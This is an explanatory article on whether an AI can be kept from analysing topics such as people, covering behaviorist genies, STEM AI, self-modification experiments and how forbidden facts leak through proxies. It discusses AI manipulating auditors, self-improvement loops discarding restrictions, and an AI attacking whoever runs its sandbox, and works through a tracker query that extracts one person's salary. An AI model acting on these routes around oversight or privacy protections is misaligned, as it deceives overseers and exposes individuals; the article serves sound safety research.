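# Restricting what a self-modifying AI is allowed to analyse: feasibility and consequences

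## What it means to restrict what an AI may analyse

Some proposals for making an advanced AI safe would keep it from thinking about certain subjects, such as human psychology, weapons, its own design, or intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. The hope is that a system that understands little about these subjects would lose its most dangerous options but stay useful for work such as chemistry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, discussed the idea in an online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. Their topic was alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its builders intend. Yudkowsky thought a solution unlikely. If one came, he expected the first deployable version to be 98% "don't think about all these topics that we do not absolutely need". The remaining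 2% would be thinking about a dangerous topic without coming up with a strategy inside it that kills everyone.

The percentages are figurative, but Yudkowsky made them lopsided for a reason. In his view, an intellectual problem becomes dangerous when solving it brings a powerful mind close to harmful strategies. He considered writing AI code and modelling people in great detail dangerous in this way. He called engineering microscopic machines lethally dangerous too, but less so. Builders would therefore choose a task that needs few of the dangerous subjects and keep the AI from analysing the others. This leaves open whether anyone can keep a capable AI from analysing a subject, and whether the restriction would last once the AI can modify itself.

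### Epistemic exclusion and the behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky's *Epistemic exclusion* (2015) defines the term as a limit that stops an AI from modelling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or lets it use only a restricted class of models that rules out the best possible predictions. Under the weaker version, an AI that runs a power grid could model household demand as a curve that rises at six in the evening, without representing why people come home then.

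The definition has an extra condition for systems that can rewrite themselves. An exclusion is reflectively stable if the system would choose to keep it when given the chance to remove it, and in that case the AI also does not want to model the excluded part. In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion with that property. He saw an obvious obstacle, which is that facts are connected, so a good model of everything else tends to fill in the missing piece. But he added that people want exclusions for practical reasons, and an exclusion can be good enough for its purpose without combining perfect ignorance of one thing with perfect prediction of the rest.

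His standard example was the behaviorist genie. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out orders of limited scope, unlike a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals by itself. *Behaviorist genie*, an article on Arbital, the online encyclopedia where Yudkowsky and others wrote about alignment, defines the term as an AI whose builders have kept it from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. The name recalls behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied what people do rather than what goes on in their heads.

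An AI with a poor understanding of minds could still understand matter and machines extremely well; Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* mentions inventing and deploying nanotechnology. Most ways of severely limiting an AI also make it useless, but this one might leave it able to change the world's situation. However, the AI would be bad at learning what people value, and its builders would still have to solve most of the other safety problems. One commenter under the Arbital article doubted that anyone would accept so large a loss of effectiveness for safety.

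### Two designs

The Arbital article sketches two ways to build such an AI. In the first, the AI may modify itself, and it has a clean internal structure that detects when a modelling problem might become a problem about minds and routes it to one of the approved models. Suppose the AI is working out why a factory's output dips on Mondays. The detector would have to recognise that the explanation involves the workers and route the question to a crude model, such as a table of absence rates.

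The detector in this design must recognise every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that humans only partly affect, which covers a great deal on Earth. It must be hard to circumvent, yet let through enough harmless computation for the AI to function. Because the AI can rewrite itself, the detector must also be reflectively stable, or the AI may remove it in its first round of improvements.

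The other design gives up self-modification. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that people build from algorithms they understand, with its power coming from something like a very large computing cluster. Its builders watch the processes it runs and the problems it works on. If human monitors have to approve each new subject, they can refuse to approve the psychology of the programmers. According to Arbital, this might mostly keep the AI from analysing its programmers, provided nothing gets around the approval list and the monitors stay vigilant. If the AI tried to open a new topic about people every second, someone would have to check each one.

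A system may also improve itself even if its developers intended it not to. People cannot rewrite how their brains do arithmetic, so they built calculators. An AI that cannot edit itself might likewise use whatever is available to build another way of thinking, if the way it thinks differs much from the way it would prefer to think. Ruling out self-improvement could put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Nobody knows how much ability the developer would give up, and Arbital gives this as one reason why MIRI did not confine its attention to designs without self-improvement.

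Present-day language models fit this second design only partly. Their builders know the training algorithm, and a model whose weights stay frozen after release does not improve itself. But according to a reply in the discussion under the article, the design's value depends on the AI's representations being "reasonably transparent and known", so that people can monitor its thoughts. The representations in large neural networks are so far transparent only in places.

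### Why anyone would want this

The motives differ, and so do the subjects they would put off limits.

The most direct risk is manipulation. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that if an AI's goal depends on what its programmers or users do, it has an instrumental reason, by default, to steer them. For instance, an AI that takes instructions will predict more success when the instructions are easy, so it has a reason to steer people towards giving easy ones. An AI with only a crude model of people would still have this reason, but it would be much less skilled at manipulating them.

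Bostrom suggested the word "mindcrime" for the mistreatment of simulated minds. A sufficiently detailed prediction of a person might itself be a conscious person, and an AI could create and discard enormous numbers of them while computing an answer.

One unusual reason to restrict what an AI may analyse is the risk from modelling minds that may not exist. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* warns that an AI thinking hard about alien civilisations could end up containing a model of a hostile superintelligence and acting under its influence.

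An AI that cannot model minds, its own included, should also find it harder to redesign itself, which lowers the risk that it improves itself beyond its overseers' control. Arbital claims only that this would make self-improvement "somewhat less accessible". The AI industry has instead given AI a larger role in AI development. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits.

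The last motive is to prevent misuse by people, which can happen even if the AI has no bad goals. Knowledge of pathogens or software flaws is dual-use, meaning that it can help or harm, and developers of public models restrict it because of who might be asking. The behaviorist genie does little to prevent misuse, since an obedient AI that understood materials very well but not minds would still be useful to someone who wanted to do harm. Arbital lists the temptation such power presents to users as the obvious disadvantage of any AI that takes orders.

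### Where a restriction can act

Restricting what an AI may analyse can mean limiting what it knows, what it computes, what it outputs, or who may ask it for an analysis. An example helps distinguish these. A laboratory uses an AI to plan chemistry experiments but does not want it to model Ana, one of its programmers, who reads each plan before it runs.

A restriction could act on what the AI knows. The staff delete Ana's emails and reviews from the training data, or apply unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge that a model already has. The AI starts work with no facts about her. She then rejects a long plan and accepts a shorter one. This gives the AI new evidence about her, and the deletion does not stop the AI from using it.

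The laboratory can also restrict what the AI computes. The AI may then hold all of Ana's reviews in memory, but the laboratory prevents any process that uses them to predict her next one. This is epistemic exclusion in the full sense, and both genie designs apply their restrictions at this point. The difficulty is recognising such a process. For example, a planner that keeps a running score of features found in successful plans has a rough model of Ana, even without any explicit reference to her.

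Restricting an AI's output does not restrict what it analyses. Suppose a filter blocks any text that profiles Ana or exploits her habits, so a visitor who asks for her weaknesses gets no answer. The AI can still work out that she skims plans on Friday evenings and submit its riskiest one at ten to six on a Friday. The plan contains only chemistry, so it passes the filter, which does not check when plans are submitted.

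Finally, the laboratory could decide who may ask. For example, it could let the security officer, but not a contractor, request an assessment of Ana. This would leave the AI's knowledge and reasoning unchanged. It would help against misuse but would not affect the questions the AI asks itself.

Where to apply the restriction depends on the motive. Mindcrime happens during the computation, even if the AI outputs nothing, so neither a filter nor a login page can prevent it. Misuse requires an answer to reach a person, so blocking the answer may be enough. Restricting computation can also make the AI less useful, since an AI that knows nothing about Ana cannot warn a colleague that a new plan repeats a mistake she caught last month. Access restrictions are easier to change, and the laboratory can adjust an access list in an afternoon. Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to restrict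 outputs and access, but most of the motives behind the genie require a restriction on computation.

### Three kinds of self-modification

All four restrictions depend on something staying as the developers left it. Tests of a restriction on a fixed system still apply to the version in use, though new inputs can expose gaps. When a system modifies itself, the tested version may no longer be running.

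*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ). θ is the neural network's weights, the numbers set by training. Σ is the scaffold, which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the network that turn a language model into an agent. A self-improving agent produces a new pair from its earlier ones and a record of how they performed. It can change θ or Σ, or build or train a successor to replace itself.

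In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and 20 test runs of itself (*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, 2026). They blocked every form of training, so any new weight values had to come from the model's own reasoning. The model sometimes failed by repeating itself until it ran out of space, and on one problem it wrote the same sentence 549 times. The researchers supplied a tool that weakens what a chosen part of the network writes along a chosen direction of its internal state. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. In five of its first eight sessions, it withdrew and left itself unchanged. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family was less careful and submitted an edit that cut its accuracy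 from 47.5% to zero.

Nobody in that experiment asked the model to touch a restriction. But unlearning, like training a model to refuse, stores its result in the weights, where such a system can now read and edit it. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote a block of weights in a copy of the model with noise and told the model only that some values were corrupted. It found and repaired the fault without seeing the original values, and the copy recovered 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks. A restriction that works by disabling part of a network might look like the same kind of fault to the system inspecting it. The noise was much cruder than careful unlearning, so this result is only a reason to test whether that happens.

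Changes to the scaffold are more common and need no access to the weights. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a frozen model with a command line and a file editor. One part of the program solves tasks, and another can rewrite the whole program, including itself. The system repeatedly produces modified versions, scores them and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Over time it devised persistent memory and performance tracking for itself, and its gains on paper review and robotics tasks carried over to grading mathematics. The model, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which version to build on next were out of its reach. Everything ran in a sandbox under human oversight.

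Persistent memory is an innocent improvement, but in the laboratory it would undo the deletion of facts about Ana within weeks, because her reviews would accumulate in a file. The system could also revise an output filter if the filter is part of the program it can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Self-Taught Optimizer of 2024, which prompts a language model for several improved versions of its own program and keeps the one with the highest score. If a restriction lowers the score, a loop like this will tend to discard it, even if the system never plans to escape.

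Overseers have one advantage with the scaffold: people can read it. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, the scaffold is a repository of source code that people can inspect before anyone runs the new version. This helps only if someone inspects it, and *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* points out that current safety frameworks schedule reassessment around training events, so a scaffold that changes between assessments goes unexamined.

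The remaining question is whether a restriction passes from an AI to its successor. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports a small-scale experiment in which successive generations of a model with 4 billion parameters train only on tasks that their own models wrote. The starting model solved none of 889 test items. Three parallel lines solved 38, 31 and 34 of them after one generation, and 67, 83 and 59 after three. Between the second and third generations, the three lines together gained 103 items but lost 66 that they had previously solved. Abilities did not pass intact from one generation to the next, even though the whole procedure aimed at them. There is no more reason to expect a restriction to survive unless someone trains for it and tests it in every generation.

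People disagree about whether building a successor counts as self-modification. A commenter under the Arbital article on known-algorithm agents saw no meaningful distinction between an AI that modifies itself and an AI that does AI design. The reply drew the line at whether people still understand what is going on. Ordinary training also changes a network, it argued, but does not change the algorithm enough for people to lose that understanding. The commenter's view is the safer basis for a restriction, because a rule that protects one system's weights and scaffold does not cover the ordinary way of replacing that system, in which engineers and models together write the code and data for the next one. The next system has the restriction only if somebody puts it in again.

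## The proposal to build AI that does not model people

The encyclopedia entry on the behaviorist genie was short. In early 2019, Ramana Kumar, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, a research fellow at MIRI, made a fuller case for keeping an AI from modelling people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, they asked safety researchers to put more effort into AI systems that work without human models, the internal representations an AI uses to predict what people think, want or will do.

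Nearly all practical safety research at the time relied on AI systems having models of people. Nobody can write down everything people value, so researchers planned to have AI systems learn it from what people say, choose and approve of. But people sometimes approve of things they would reject with more information or time to think. An AI that learns from approval learns what looks good to people, and Kumar and Garrabrant thought this would make its work harder to check.

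### Audits that the AI can predict

Suppose a city wants an AI to design its transit system. The AI's builders think it is safe but are not certain, so they run it in a sandbox, first on data from an invented city and then on stranger invented data. The designs look sensible and come with supporting evidence. Should the city build one of these designs?

Kumar and Garrabrant would trust an AI's transit design more if the AI had no model of humans. An AI that knows about transit but not about people can get a design past auditors mainly by making a good one. If it also knows what impresses auditors, it can produce designs that appeal to them, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to find than a good design.

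An AI that knows its auditors well could make their approval much less reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten of the AI's designs is good and that the auditors pass 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about the auditors, they pass 5% of the bad ones by mistake, so a design that passes is good with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or two in three. If the AI knows the auditors well enough to get half of its bad designs past them, the probability falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45), or one in six, even though the auditors are as careful as before.

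Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past papers instead of the subject, so that their exam mark increasingly reflects skill at passing exams rather than what they know.

Removing the human model does not make the audit fully independent. When auditors reject a flawed design, engineers adjust the AI and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws the auditors miss. Kumar and Garrabrant considered this pressure weaker than the pressure from an AI with a human model, because it acts only between versions, whereas an AI with a human model can aim for the auditors' approval throughout its own search for a design.

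One commenter under the essay pointed out that transit is an unusually easy case. Travel times and reliability measure a transit system without reference to anyone's opinion, and there is no comparably short way to write down human values in general. This limits the argument, because auditors can use such measures to check any AI, including one that models people, and when no such measures exist it is hard to set the task without describing what people want.

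### Bugs, manipulation and threats

Kumar and Garrabrant also considered ordinary programming mistakes, such as a bug that makes an AI built for a limited task pursue a goal without limit, with a plus sign where there should be a minus. If the goal concerns abstract puzzles, the result may still be catastrophic, but the AI is not aiming at anything people care about. If the goal refers to human preferences, the AI might pursue what people most want to avoid.

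OpenAI had a small version of this bug when it trained its GPT-2 language model on human ratings. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, so the model pursued low ratings. That alone would have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the term that keeps the output close to natural language, so the text stayed fluent. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. Because the model was trained on human ratings, the bug made its output offensive rather than merely broken.

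It isn't clear that avoiding human models makes the worst outcomes less likely. Another commenter argued that an AI indifferent to people would have no qualms about threatening them, while an AI with slightly wrong values might keep some compassion.

Knowledge of people also makes it easier to hide activity from them, break into their systems and manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant claimed that modelling people is very close to manipulating them "in design space", meaning that a system that does one differs little from a system that does the other. A commenter found this unconvincing and gave the example of a police data analyst who fits a simple statistical formula to crime records to predict which cases detectives will solve. The formula models people in a sense, but it is not close to being a plan for a crime that detectives could not solve.

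The example works against crude models, but not necessarily against an AI with a detailed understanding of its overseers. Garrabrant later gave a better reason for the worry. By 2021 he was mainly concerned with whether overseers could tell modelling from manipulation. He thought people might, after perhaps twenty years of serious effort, learn to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that models people for a legitimate purpose from one that models them to manipulate them. On this view, a ban on all human modelling is easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone.

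The essay's argument about threats concerns an AI that works as intended. If an AI accurately represents what people value and tries to protect it, someone who wants something from the AI can threaten what people value. A commenter noted that this has little to do with bugs, since anyone can threaten an agent that has goals. But carrying out a threat against an AI that cares only about theorems would harm people less.

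### Models of people that may be people

On mindcrime, Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that an AI that models humans is more likely than other AIs to run computations that matter morally, because its models may share whatever makes humans matter.

Arbital's *Mindcrime* gives the example of an AI trying to predict a man called Fred. In some of its hypotheses Fred is suffering, and a model detailed enough to be a person, though not Fred himself, might suffer too. When new evidence rules out a hypothesis, the AI stops running it, which on this view could amount to killing someone.

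An advanced AI would probably find more efficient methods than simulating each possible version of a person exactly. But Yudkowsky argues that an efficient model covering many possible versions might still contain enough person-like computation to be conscious. The problem could also arise in ordinary tasks, since even reading the instructions on a toaster oven involves working out what their writer meant. The AI could create more models than there are living people, because it may consider many possibilities for each person.

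One response is a test that Yudkowsky calls a nonperson predicate, which gives any program one of two labels: "definitely not a person" or "don't know". A test that always answers "don't know" makes no mistakes but is useless, because it never approves a model the AI could use. Approving a whole class of programs is risky, even if the class seems harmless. For example, a large enough simulated gravitational system could encode a computer that runs a person. Builders also cannot safely ask the AI to work out what consciousness is, because answering might involve the models they are trying to avoid.

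Restricting the AI to a narrow class of crude human models avoids much of this difficulty, since the builders only need to be confident that those models are not conscious. How much this matters depends on whether running the right computation is enough to make a person, which is an open philosophical question.

Kumar and Garrabrant add that humans pursue goals, so an AI built to predict them may develop parts that pursue goals of their own. They expect this to raise the risk only slightly.

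### What the builders would give up

The essay covers the proposal's difficulties as fully as the arguments for it. One difficulty is that even if the builders succeed, and their AI proves theorems or manufactures materials atom by atom without any human model, it is unclear how anyone would use it to bring about a good future. Giving some people, or everyone, a very powerful system that does not represent human values does not ensure that the future reflects those values.

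Builders would also struggle to keep human information out of the task. A transit system exists to carry people, so a description of the task includes information about them. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever wrote them. This leakage is not specific to human models, and the next section explains how it works.

Tasks would also be harder to specify for an AI that does not model people. Precise objectives tend to leave out things that people care about, which is one reason researchers want an AI to infer what its users mean. An AI without a human model cannot do this, so people would have to write a complete specification for each job. Modelling people may also be the best way to do many kinds of work, so a developer who avoids it may lose to one who doesn't.

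A reply under the essay combined several of these difficulties into one argument about information. An AI could behave in a vast number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain, so ten bits leave about one in a thousand. The most useful AI would get the most bits and interpret them correctly, but such an AI would understand people very well. The reply concluded that avoiding human models limits how useful an AI can be.

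This argument is weaker for tasks that people can specify briefly. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a program can learn to play superbly by playing against itself. How much this weakens the argument overall depends on how much valuable work is like Go.

Kumar and Garrabrant argued that builders should decide early whether to use human modelling, because they must do it very well if it is a good idea and should not do it at all if it is a bad one. Another commenter doubted that a clean choice was available, since pressure to reduce the total amount of human modelling might leave only the implicit kind, which is harder to find and understand.

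### STEM AI

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger assessed a concrete version of the idea, which he called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would then use transparency tools, which let people inspect a model's internal processing, to check that it was not reasoning about anything outside those fields.

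Hubinger expected that the best possible model for these problems would probably be dangerous because, like most systems with goals, it would have an instrumental reason to act against human interests. The hope is that a model confined to scientific problems never considers such actions.

Hubinger noticed that a model confined to permitted problems could, while solving them, create another model that analyses forbidden ones. Developers would have to prevent the model from creating processes that search for solutions by themselves, or ensure that any such process optimises only for its immediate task. Hubinger thought that the absence of human models might make either condition easier to enforce, because modelling an agent may push a system towards behaving like one. He did not claim that anyone knew how to enforce them.

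The cost of training such an AI depends largely on how hard scientific problems are to learn compared with language. Hubinger thought the approach would severely restrict the AI's usefulness, but that it might still bring enormous benefits through work such as protein folding or nanotechnology. Those benefits could give a group enough of a lead to invest heavily in making more general AI safe.

STEM AI would not help with alignment research, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about people. Hubinger considered this a serious disadvantage, since an important use for the first advanced AI may be to help align the next. Technology from a STEM AI could also make powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer. He suggested steering the system towards technology that might help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain in a computer, but was unsure this would work.

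### Human oversight also teaches the AI about people

Garrabrant defended the approach in a conversation with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, on 28 February 2021. He argued that AI might be able to do excellent scientific work without models of humans, that this might be substantially safer, and that the scientific work might be enough to put the world on a safe course. He thought the whole plan had a small chance of working, but one large enough to deserve attention.

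Shah thought that the task determines how much an AI learns about people, more than the training method does. An AI for physics has little reason to model anyone, even if people train it, whereas an AI for marketing has strong reason to. During the conversation he accepted that an AI learns more about people if they judge its reasoning as well as its results. Results in physics contain little information about humans, but judgements about good and bad reasoning contain much more. Shah guessed, with numbers he said he had made up, that such feedback might increase the information about humans in a physics AI tenfold, but in a marketing AI by only 1%.

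Avoiding human models also means giving up much of the human oversight of how the AI thinks. The AI would have to discover how to reason by trial and error, and its reasoning might be alien to the people checking it. If people guide its reasoning instead, it learns about them, which makes manipulation harder to detect. Garrabrant said these risks differ in kind and wanted researchers to work on both. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and thought the plan that kept it was more than a hundred times as likely to work as the plan that avoided human models.

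Shah mostly accepted the safety case for a system somewhat smarter than people, because an AI that doesn't understand people would struggle to deceive them. He was much more afraid of a vastly smarter system without human models. If it had goals, it would probably seek resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the world, including the people in it. It could learn quickly and then turn on them. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever.

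An audience member asked about reasoning about agents in general, without mention of humans. An AI that had never heard of people might still understand that some agent must be running its sandbox, and attack that agent. Both speakers leaned towards putting this kind of reasoning off limits too. Garrabrant worried that powerful problem-solving might require it, which would defeat many plans.

### Would a safe AI need to be ignorant of people?

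Paul Christiano was the commenter who doubted that anyone would accept so large a loss of effectiveness, according to a copy of the Arbital entry that shows his name above the comment. He also proposed iterated distillation and amplification, a method that trains AI systems in repeated rounds to learn from human experts who have AI helpers. Christiano thought the behaviorist genie might become relevant one day, but not before researchers ran out of urgent problems. He believed people would accept the loss only if the world became very well coordinated and every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed.

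He also objected, more fundamentally, that it was hard to imagine an AI that its builders could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He thought losing control at that point would be "a super scary bug", a sign that something was badly wrong and would probably cause harm in some other way.

A commenter on the 2019 essay raised a similar objection, arguing that if builders had such fine control over an AI's knowledge, many safety problems would disappear anyway. A defender of the proposal replied that this was the proposal's appeal. The defender argued that the first developers of very capable AI will be short of time and experience, and that being able to align a system with a narrow set of abilities doesn't mean they can align one with a wider set. But the defender conceded that nobody knew how to formally define a list of permitted subjects.

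Keeping an AI ignorant of people could also be worthwhile as one of several safeguards, even if it is imperfect. Suppose an AI has three safeguards, each with a 60% chance of preventing an accident, and one success is enough. The chance of safety is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, if they fail independently, but 60% if they always fail together. Ignorance of people might fail for different reasons than training on human values, so it could add protection.

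These replies support the restriction as an additional safeguard, or for a limited period. They do little to justify relying on it when a system has a reason to deceive people and lacks only the knowledge to do so. Such a system may soon gain that knowledge if it can also modify itself or build a successor.

### After the turn to human text

Kumar and Garrabrant hoped that promoting some lines of research over others would make AI less likely to develop human models by default. They suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to do so than one trained on human text and video. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes how developers instead built today's leading models by training ever larger networks on the internet and the world's books, an approach that still works. Predicting what people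 write rewards a network for learning how they think. To apply the 2019 proposal to such a model, developers would have to filter people out of the training data or remove the knowledge afterwards, which a later section examines.

The closest recent project is a startup, Ineffable Intelligence, rather than a safety proposal. In January 2026, Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) reported that Silver was leaving to start the firm. He is known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, announced an investment in April and described the aim as learning beyond the limits of human-generated data. Huang and Lin, who are investors in the firm, describe in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* an agent that learns only from the consequences of its own actions,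 with no pre-training and no imitation of people.

Such an agent would begin without the models of people that text provides. But the investors hope that it will rediscover language, which is a means of dealing with other minds. The project's goal is to surpass human knowledge, not to keep the system ignorant of people. The agent would have goals and would develop its own way of reasoning, the combination that worried Shah. If the project succeeded, it would remove one objection to the 2019 proposal, that AI must learn general reasoning from humans to be competitive, but it would not show that such a system is safe.

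LawZero, a non-profit research organisation founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, has a concern closer to Kumar and Garrabrant's. Its paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* warns that models trained to predict text may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. But LawZero proposes removing the goals and keeping the knowledge. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a system that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. The system's training data attribute each claim to a source, so that it can distinguish what is true from what somebody has said. It still has to understand people well enough to know that they can be wrong or lie.

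## Why a forbidden topic can be inferred from permitted ones

Information about people leaks into tasks such as designing a transit system, and information about subjects unrelated to people leaks in the same way. Yudkowsky gave two examples of such subjects in 2015, a basement and the number 333.

Yudkowsky asked how anyone would make an AI that could predict everything else in the world extremely well but did not know, or want to know, what was inside your basement. Suppose the basement contains a pump that starts when it rains. The AI is forbidden to represent the basement, but it has to predict the electricity bill, a faint hum in the kitchen and the flow of water in the drain outside, which all rise after heavy rain. The simplest way to predict them together is to keep one internal quantity that switches on with the rain and raises all three. This quantity has no location and is not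 labelled "pump", but it does everything a model of the pump would do. Yudkowsky expected many simple attempts at an exclusion to end this way, with something that is not technically a model of the basement but plays the same role. A permitted quantity that correlates with a forbidden one is usually called a "proxy".

His other example is a mathematician who must never know or care whether 333 is a prime number, meaning one that only 1 and itself divide. An old check called casting out nines shows that it is not prime. If a number's digits add up to a multiple of nine, then nine divides the number, and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The mathematician would have to forget this rule whenever those three digits appeared, and avoid multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1). Even then, it could work out the answer by counting primes. There are 67 primes up to 332 and still only 67 up to 334, so 333 cannot be prime. Blocking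 this count would damage the mathematician's knowledge of primes in general.

Deleting data could help with the basement, since an AI that never sees the bill, the hum or the drain has nothing to explain. But deletion does not hide the factors of 333, because a system that can do arithmetic can work them out even if nobody ever showed it a sentence about 333.

### Four kinds of entanglement

In 2021, Yudkowsky remarked that a safe AI would mostly be one that does not think about dangerous topics. A commenter replied by sorting the connections between facts into kinds. The commenter called these connections entanglement, meaning that facts depend on one another, so knowing some of them gives information about the rest.

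The most familiar kind of connection is causal. Rain causes the pump to run, and the pump causes the hum, so the hum is evidence of both. Two things can also be connected because a third causes both. The commenter included a less obvious kind, in which two things affect a third and the AI sees only the instances where the third happened. In the chemistry laboratory, for example, the AI must not model Ana, the programmer who reviews its plans. Suppose she approves a plan only if it is cautious or she is in a hurry, and the AI receives results only from approved plans. When it receives results from a reckless plan, it can conclude that Ana was in a hurry, although nobody recorded that.

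Entanglement can also be constitutive, meaning that one thing is made of another. A computer is usually made of wires, so thinking about computers involves thinking about wires. Similarly, an AI that may analyse companies but not people has difficulty avoiding people, because a company's staff make its decisions. Greater distance between the AI and the subject does not weaken this connection, though it might weaken a causal one.

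Things made for a purpose contain information about that purpose. A lock reflects what its maker expected burglars to do, so an AI that is allowed to study locks but not crime can learn a lot about burglars' tools. One commenter also counted two things as linked when they serve the same purpose, and two purposes as linked when one thing serves both.

The last kind is logical. One thing may work in the same way as another, so understanding the first means partly understanding the second. The equations for how a disease spreads through a town also roughly describe how a rumour spreads. An AI that knows epidemics well but is forbidden to study persuasion therefore already understands more about persuasion than its builders might think.

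The commenter added a problem that concerns skill more than facts. A system that works hard on one subject develops general ways of thinking that help it learn other subjects faster. A biologist who knows statistics but has never studied economics will learn economics faster than a beginner who doesn't know statistics. Builders can list the facts of a forbidden subject and delete them, but they can't delete statistics without also making the system worse at biology.

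The commenter also proposed a way to test this. Researchers would train a network to recognise many kinds of image but make it unable to tell two particular kinds apart, then measure how much further training it needs to distinguish them. If the two kinds are entangled with everything else the network recognises, a little further training should be enough.

### How many hints it takes

Information theory gives an exact condition for when permitted data hide a fact. Let H be the forbidden fact and X everything the AI may see. The mutual information between them is

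I(H;X) = Σ P(h,x) · log₂ [ P(h,x) / (P(h) · P(x)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. It measures, in bits, how much X reduces uncertainty about H on average. It equals zero only if H and X are independent, so that no possible observation changes the probability of H. In that case even a perfect reasoner is left with its original guess. If I(H;X) is above zero, some observations shift the odds, and a restriction on topics has left a leak.

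A small leak soon adds up. Suppose H is a yes-or-no fact, with both answers equally likely, and each permitted signal matches the truth 70% of the time. One signal carries only about 0.12 bits. But if n signals err independently, an AI can take a majority vote, which is right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n,k) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k larger than n/2.

With five signals, the vote is right if three, four or five of them are right. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to about 84%. The vote is right about 92% of the time with 11 signals and 97% with 21.

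This makes it hard to hide H by deleting evidence. If the builders find and remove 10 of the 21 signals, the AI still recovers H 92% of the time. If they remove 16, it still does so 84% of the time. If the signals are weaker, the AI only needs more of them. About 350 signals that are each right only 55% of the time bring the vote back to 97%, and the training data of a large language model contain many millions of documents.

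The calculation depends on the signals being independent. If 21 newspapers reprint the same report, the AI has one signal and stays at 70%. Real documents are often copied from one another, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Dependence can also help the AI. Suppose one file contains a random digit, and another contains the last digit of the sum of that digit and a secret digit. Neither file alone gives any information about the secret, but someone who has both can recover it by subtraction. A filter that checks documents one at a time would approve both.

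Mutual information also assumes a reasoner with unlimited time to think. Such a reasoner is never uncertain about whether 333 is prime, so by this measure there is nothing to hide, although a real mathematician might not know the answer. An encrypted file usually contains enough information to determine its contents, but nobody has the computing power to extract them. Real restrictions can therefore hold in a weaker sense, because the inference is too hard for the system as it is now. That protection weakens as the system improves its own reasoning, even if it never changes the restriction or sees any new data.

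### What statisticians found when they tried to hide records

People who publish statistics have long had this problem. A hospital or a census office wants to release totals about groups without revealing anything about one person. An obvious rule is to refuse any question about a very small group. In 1979 Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed that a kind of query they called a tracker can almost always get around this rule.

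Suppose a laboratory has 100 employees, and its database refuses to give totals for fewer than 5 people or more than 95. Somebody wants Ana's salary and knows that she is the only programmer hired in 2019. The database refuses a direct question. So the snooper picks a harmless property that about half the staff have, such as working on the first floor, and asks for four payroll totals:

- everyone on the first floor: 2,500,000
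- everyone not on the first floor: 2,700,000
- everyone who is on the first floor or is a programmer hired in 2019: 2,500,000
- everyone who is not on the first floor or is a programmer hired in 2019: 2,761,000

Together, the last two totals count Ana twice and every other employee once. Subtracting the first two totals leaves her salary, 61,000. Each question covered 50 or 51 people, well within the rule. The snooper did not need to know which floor she works on.

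Making the answers slightly wrong protects the secret only if the errors are large enough, and in 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved how large they have to be. Suppose a database holds one secret yes-or-no entry for each of n people and answers questions of the form "how many people in this group have a yes?" with an error of at most E. Someone who can ask about every possible group can then look for any list of entries whose counts are all within E of the answers. Some people may have a yes in this list but a no in the database. The list's count for this group is the size of the group, and the true count is zero. Both are within E of the database's answer, so the group contains at most 2E people. The same holds for the opposite mistakes, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, it is right for at least 96% of them.

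Asking about every possible group is impractical because the number of groups doubles with each extra person. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that an efficient procedure recovers nearly all the entries from a modest number of random questions if the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people. Protecting the entries against that many questions requires errors at least of that order.

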